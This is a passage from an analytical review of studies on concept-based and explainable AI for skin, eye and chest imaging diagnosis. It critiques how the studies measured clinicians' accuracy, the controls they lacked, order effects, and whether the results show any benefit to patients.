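The seven dermatologists who edited had 55 right answers, compared with the 54.6 expected at the non-editors' rate (p = .46, one-tailed). The reported standard errors imply a 95% interval for the difference from about 11 percentage points worse to 12 points better, so editing could still help or harm by a clinically important amount. The dermatologists also chose whether to edit, so this comparison has the same self-selection problem as those with lay participants.

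The edits often made the concepts more accurate without making the model's diagnosis more accurate. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model gives weight to different concepts than dermatologists do. The concept list may also contain too little information, since many SkinCon diagnoses stayed wrong in the simulations by Shin and colleagues even after a perfect expert had corrected every concept.

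One of these explanations calls for a better label predictor, and the other for a better list of concepts. A first step in telling them apart would be to give the model the annotated concepts for the ten photographs. If it still misdiagnosed the same three, even perfect edits by the dermatologists could not have corrected those diagnoses. The next step would be to check whether any label predictor could diagnose those three from the same concepts.

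### Agreement with the model and the missing control groups

In the 88 readings without edits, participants gave the same diagnosis as the model 81.8% of the time. Furby and colleagues interpret this as over-trust, since the model was right on only 70% of the photographs. In the 32 readings with edits, participants agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. The researchers conclude that editing helped people trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted.

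Another possible explanation is that disagreement caused the editing, since a dermatologist who already disagrees with the model has more reason to move a slider. The model's 70% accuracy also covers all 120 readings. If the model was right on half of the 32 edited readings, it was right on 68 of the other 88, or 77%, which is much closer to 81.8%. Two competent readers also often agree without influencing each other, and the participants reported putting little weight on the model's predictions.

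A comparison group that read the photographs without the model would have helped settle this by showing how often dermatologists reach the model's diagnosis on their own. It would also have shown whether the model helped them. The 12 participants were right on 78.3% of readings, more often than the model, but they might have scored 75% or 85% without it.

Other control groups would have answered other questions:

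| Groups to compare | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No support and label-only support | The effect of the model's diagnosis |
| Label-only support and visible concepts | The effect of seeing the findings |
| Visible concepts and editable concepts | The effect of being able to correct them |
| "Present" or "absent" and a probability | The effect of stating uncertainty |

Everyone in the dermatology study could edit, so it offers no comparison between readings with and without that option. It compares only sliders with shading (49 of 60 readings right) and sliders without it (45 of 60), and the difference was not significant (p = .09, one-tailed).

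Dermatologists are hard to recruit, and dividing 12 of them among four or five groups would leave two or three in each. Each dermatologist could instead have read some lesions with each kind of support, so that differences in skill between readers would largely cancel out. The researchers would rotate the lesions among the readers so that no kind of support was tested mainly on easy ones.

### A concept model for eye tumours

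Wu and colleagues studied tumours of the choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina. Their model, MMCBM, distinguishes melanoma from haemangioma (a benign tumour of blood vessels) and from cancer that has spread to the eye. The figures below come from the preprint. *Nature Communications* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 and lists an author correction, so the final figures may differ.

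The data came from 750 patients at Beijing Tongren Hospital: 542 with melanoma, 128 with haemangioma and 80 with cancer from elsewhere. Patients had one or more of three kinds of image, two that use dye to show blood flow and one ultrasound. Wu and colleagues built the model as follows:

1. GPT-4 extracted phrases such as "late-stage staining" from the written reports of 97 patients and merged those with similar meanings.
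2. Two senior ophthalmologists checked the list, removing five concepts and adding 12. The final list had 103.
3. For each concept, a simple classifier learned to separate images with the finding from images without it. The direction that best separates the two groups represents the concept.
4. A new image gets a score for how closely it lines up with each direction, and a linear label predictor turns the 103 scores into a diagnosis.

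The researchers report performance mainly as the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a reader's "melanoma" answers that are right, for example) and recall (the share of melanomas the reader finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

MMCBM scored 91.0%, compared with 89.2% for a network without concepts. The confidence intervals overlap, so using concepts reduced accuracy little, if at all, on patients from this hospital.

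### What the 42% improvement measures

Six residents (doctors in specialist training) and two senior specialists from the same hospital diagnosed cases first without the model and two months later with it. Wu and colleagues write in the abstract that the model "boosts the diagnostic accuracy of physicians by 42%".

| | Residents alone | Residents with model | Seniors alone | Seniors with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
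| Accuracy | 51.9% | 65.5% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Precision | 40.5% | 54.3% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| Recall | 40.9% | 55.5% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| F1 | 38.5% | 54.7% | 84.6% | 85.7% |

The 42% is the relative rise in the residents' F1 score, from 38.5 to 54.7. Their accuracy rose by 13.6 percentage points, or 26% in relative terms. The seniors' accuracy didn't change, and their F1 score rose by about one point. The abstract therefore presents a rise in residents' F1 score as a rise in accuracy for physicians in general.

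The residents' results also look weaker next to two simple strategies. The test set had 58 patients, 39 of them with melanoma. The doctors probably read these cases, since the seniors' 91.4% corresponds to 53 right answers out of 58. If so, always answering "melanoma" would have been right 67% of the time, slightly more often than the residents were with the model. The residents were still doing more than guessing the most common tumour, because that strategy would have an F1 score of only about 27% when averaged over the three tumours, as the researchers appear to have done. But a resident who copied the model's diagnosis would have reached an F1 score of about 91% instead of 54.7%.

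The preprint doesn't make clear whether the residents saw the model's diagnosis. It describes the help as access to the ten highest-scoring concepts, with scores the doctors could adjust, but elsewhere refers to help from "the model's predictions". The residents may have seen only the concepts, in which case the study tested whether those were useful as hints, or they may also have seen the diagnosis and often overruled it when it was right. A hospital that wanted to use the model would need to know what the residents were shown.

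### Whether the eye doctors corrected anything

The doctors could adjust the concept scores, but the results don't include how many adjustments they made or how these affected the diagnosis. Without that information, the gain can't be credited to corrections, because the residents may have improved just by reading the list.

On the test patients, about 54% of the model's ten highest-scoring concepts matched the ophthalmologists' annotations, and those ten included about 55% of the annotated findings. A doctor would therefore typically see about five findings that the experts had recorded and five that they hadn't. The senior doctors were best able to tell these apart, but their diagnoses barely improved. The residents' diagnoses did improve, although they were less likely to know which findings to reject. This pattern suggests that the benefit came more from reminding inexperienced doctors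 what to look for than from experienced doctors correcting the model.

The model diagnoses very well even though its list is so unreliable, which may be a sign of leakage. If so, a doctor's accurate correction could make the diagnosis worse. Wu and colleagues say that adjustments can correct the model's predictions, but showing this would require a count of the diagnoses that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

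### Order effects and the lack of a label-only group

Every doctor read the cases first without the model and then with it. Wu and colleagues left two months between the readings so that the doctors would forget the cases. But the residents, who worked at a hospital that specialises in these tumours, went on learning during that time, and a second attempt at the same cases might have been easier anyway. The seniors' steady scores don't rule out these effects, because two specialists who were already right on 91% of cases had little room to improve.

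Reversing the order for half of the residents would separate the two effects. Let M be the effect of the model and T the effect of two months' training and a second attempt:

```
Without the model, then with it:   change =  M + T
With the model, then without it:   change = −M + T
Half the difference:               [(M + T) − (−M + T)] / 2 = M
```

The first group alone gives only M + T, so we can't tell how much of the 13.6 points comes from each. A weakness of the method is that residents who start with the model may learn from it and do better later without it, which would make M look smaller than it is. Such learning would also matter because Wu and colleagues suggest using the model to teach junior doctors. Testing that suggestion would require giving residents new cases to diagnose without the model after they had used it.

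The study also has no group that saw only the model's diagnosis. In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, the model's answer alone accounted for most of the gain over no support. An ordinary network was almost as accurate as MMCBM, and showing the residents only its diagnosis might have helped them as much or more.

### Dermatologists who saw explanations

The closest comparison comes from research on melanoma. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Most explained a diagnosis by highlighting parts of the image, and only eight used written explanations based on concepts dermatologists know.

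Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested such a system with 116 clinicians in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. The clinicians' trust and confidence increased, but neither is the same as accuracy, since a clinician can become more confident about lesions she gets wrong.

The later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did measure accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that gave detailed explanations in dermatological terms than with a standard AI that gave none. This is much better evidence on the value of explanations than either editing study provides, because both conditions included an AI. The effect is small, though. If half the images were melanomas, it amounts to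 about one more correct diagnosis per 36 lesions.

The dermatologists' eyes also stopped on more points when they disagreed with the AI or when a lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. Corrections usually start with a disagreement, so clinicians may find correcting a model most tiring on the lesions where correction matters most.

### Why scoring explanations is a poor substitute

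Rafferty and colleagues built XpertXAI, a concept model for chest X-rays that uses concepts chosen by radiologists. A radiologist with over ten years' experience scored its explanations and those of five other methods from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant) on 40 X-rays with lung cancer and 20 healthy ones. Methods that highlight parts of the image mostly scored 0, often because they pointed to clear areas of lung or to places outside the lungs. XpertXAI scored higher than all of them. But its concepts were in the radiologist's own vocabulary, so it would probably score well for relevance whether or not its explanations would help anyone find a tumour.

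Harmanani and colleagues show how much such scores can differ from accuracy. Their system, MedCBR, predicts findings and a diagnosis from a breast image, then has a language model write an explanation that refers to clinical guidelines. A breast radiologist scored the reasoning on 20 cases without knowing the true diagnoses. The table compares MedCBR with Qwen2.5VL, a general-purpose model, on ultrasound. The last two columns show accuracy on a larger set of images.

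| | Findings interpreted correctly | Findings combined coherently | Cancers detected | Benign lesions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCBR | 95.4% | 98.3% | 82.5% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5VL | 100% | 100% | 30.0% | 0% |

The model with perfect scores for its reasoning missed most cancers and classified every benign lesion as malignant. Harmanani and colleagues suggest that such models output whichever findings simplify the explanation, even if the image doesn't show them. Someone who reads only the explanation will find nothing wrong with it.

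MedCBR predicts the diagnosis directly from the image, so it is also not a CBM in the sense used here, and correcting a finding would change only the explanation. The language model is even instructed to assume that the diagnosis is correct. Harmanani and colleagues warn that clinicians may trust these explanations too much. A fluent justification of a wrong diagnosis seems especially likely to mislead them.

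### Clinicians' uncertainty about findings

Furby and colleagues grouped any edits that dermatologists made to express doubt, such as setting a slider to 0.6, with edits made out of curiosity, as they did for Blackjack. The eye doctors' adjustable scores measure how well an image matches a concept, so a doctor who sets one to 0.6 isn't saying that a finding is 60% likely, although it looks that way on screen.

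Clinicians' uncertainty has had a clearer role in training. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* trained a model to outline the tissue patterns used to determine how aggressive a prostate tumour is. The training used descriptions of these patterns from 54 pathologists and soft labels, which can express uncertainty, from 1,015 images. The model's outlines matched the reference about as well as, or slightly better than, those of a model that predicted the grades directly (0.713 against 0.691 on a measure of overlap, where 1 is perfect). The pathologists supplied the training data, but the result doesn't show whether a pathologist would diagnose better with the model's help.

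### Deployment and evidence from patients

The studies described above tested readers or models on images that had already been collected, and didn't follow patients to see whether the AI changed their treatment or health. Wu and colleagues write that clinical use would require randomised trials and prospective studies, which enrol patients before the outcome is known.

Research on AI for eye melanoma in general is at a similar stage. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* reviews 13 diagnostic studies published between 2012 and 2025. Most used existing records from a single institution.

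Some medical AI systems with no reported concept bottleneck have gone further, to prospective studies. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared an AI with dermatologists at several German centres, and the AI performed better. But the researchers did not examine explanations or the AI's effect on dermatologists' treatment decisions. For diabetic eye disease, *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a system that raised primary care doctors' accuracy from 81.0% to 92.3%. When clinics used it prospectively, patients managed their diabetes better and were more likely to attend specialist appointments. These are intermediate outcomes, not final ones such as preserved sight, and they don't show whether correcting concepts would help.

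### From a better reading to a healthier patient

Even if a good trial showed that editable concepts make clinicians more accurate, whether patients benefit would still depend on how common the disease is, how long the corrections take, who makes the final decision and what treatment follows.

Disease is far more common in reader studies than in clinics. In the dermatology study by Furby and colleagues, half of the readings were of melanomas. Participants recognised the melanoma in 53 of 60 readings and called a harmless keratosis melanoma in 19 of 60, so 74% of their "melanoma" answers were right. The table applies those rates to 1,000 lesions, 20 of them melanomas. This proportion is invented, but it is less extreme than the study's. The second and third rows each add 2.8 points to balanced accuracy, the same gain as in the eye-tracking study.

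| | Melanomas found | Harmless lesions called melanoma | "Melanoma" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from the study | 17.7 of 20 | 310 | 5% |
| All improvement on melanomas | 18.8 of 20 | 310 | 6% |
| All improvement on harmless lesions | 17.7 of 20 | 255 | 6% |

The same gain in accuracy could come from finding one more melanoma or from avoiding 55 false alarms, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which. The number of false alarms here is an overestimate, because real dermatologists would be more reluctant to say "melanoma" if they knew it was rare, but a single figure still wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of improvement.

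Corrections also take time. If each check takes three seconds, checking 22 skin concepts adds more than a minute per lesion, so a busy clinic may have to see fewer patients. By contrast, the AI for diabetic eye disease shortened the typical assessment from 14.7 to 11.3 seconds per eye. A trial of editable concepts should therefore measure how many patients a clinician can see as well as how many she diagnoses correctly.

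Over-reliance on the model matters most where nobody checks the result. If a specialist reviews every case, a resident's better first guess may make no difference to the patient, since the two specialists in the eye study did no better with the model. The model would help more at hospitals without a specialist, but doctors there are least able to notice its mistakes, and the scanners and patients may differ from those in Beijing. A trial would therefore have to include such hospitals.

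The consequences of a diagnosis also vary. A doctor who suspects melanoma on the skin can usually remove the lesion and send it to a pathologist, who catches many of the false alarms. In the eye, a biopsy is risky, and *Predicting Malignant Transformation of Choroidal Nevi Using Machine Learning* notes that doctors usually diagnose melanoma there from examination and imaging. A wrong reading can therefore lead directly to the wrong treatment. An F1 score counts false alarms and missed melanomas the same way, but according to *Deep learning for early diagnosis of uveal melanoma*, a patient with a harmless mole in the eye may undergo radiotherapy or lose the eye after a false alarm, while a missed melanoma may spread and kill.

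When eye doctors can't tell a mole from a small melanoma, they often monitor the lesion for growth. A clinician's stated uncertainty could improve the choice between monitoring and treating, because a 60% chance of melanoma and a 95% chance might call for different actions. Waiting carries a risk, since tumours that grow during observation are more likely to spread. A more accurate probability would help patients only if it led doctors to treat more of the dangerous tumours early or leave more of the harmless ones alone.

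Proving an effect on survival would be very hard for this disease. About six people per million develop it each year, so a country of 60 million has about 360 new cases a year. Even if every patient joined a trial, it would take years to enrol enough of them and longer to see whose cancer spread. Researchers could first measure treatment decisions, such as how many patients with harmless lesions avoid radiotherapy. They could measure effects on health much sooner by studying a more common condition.
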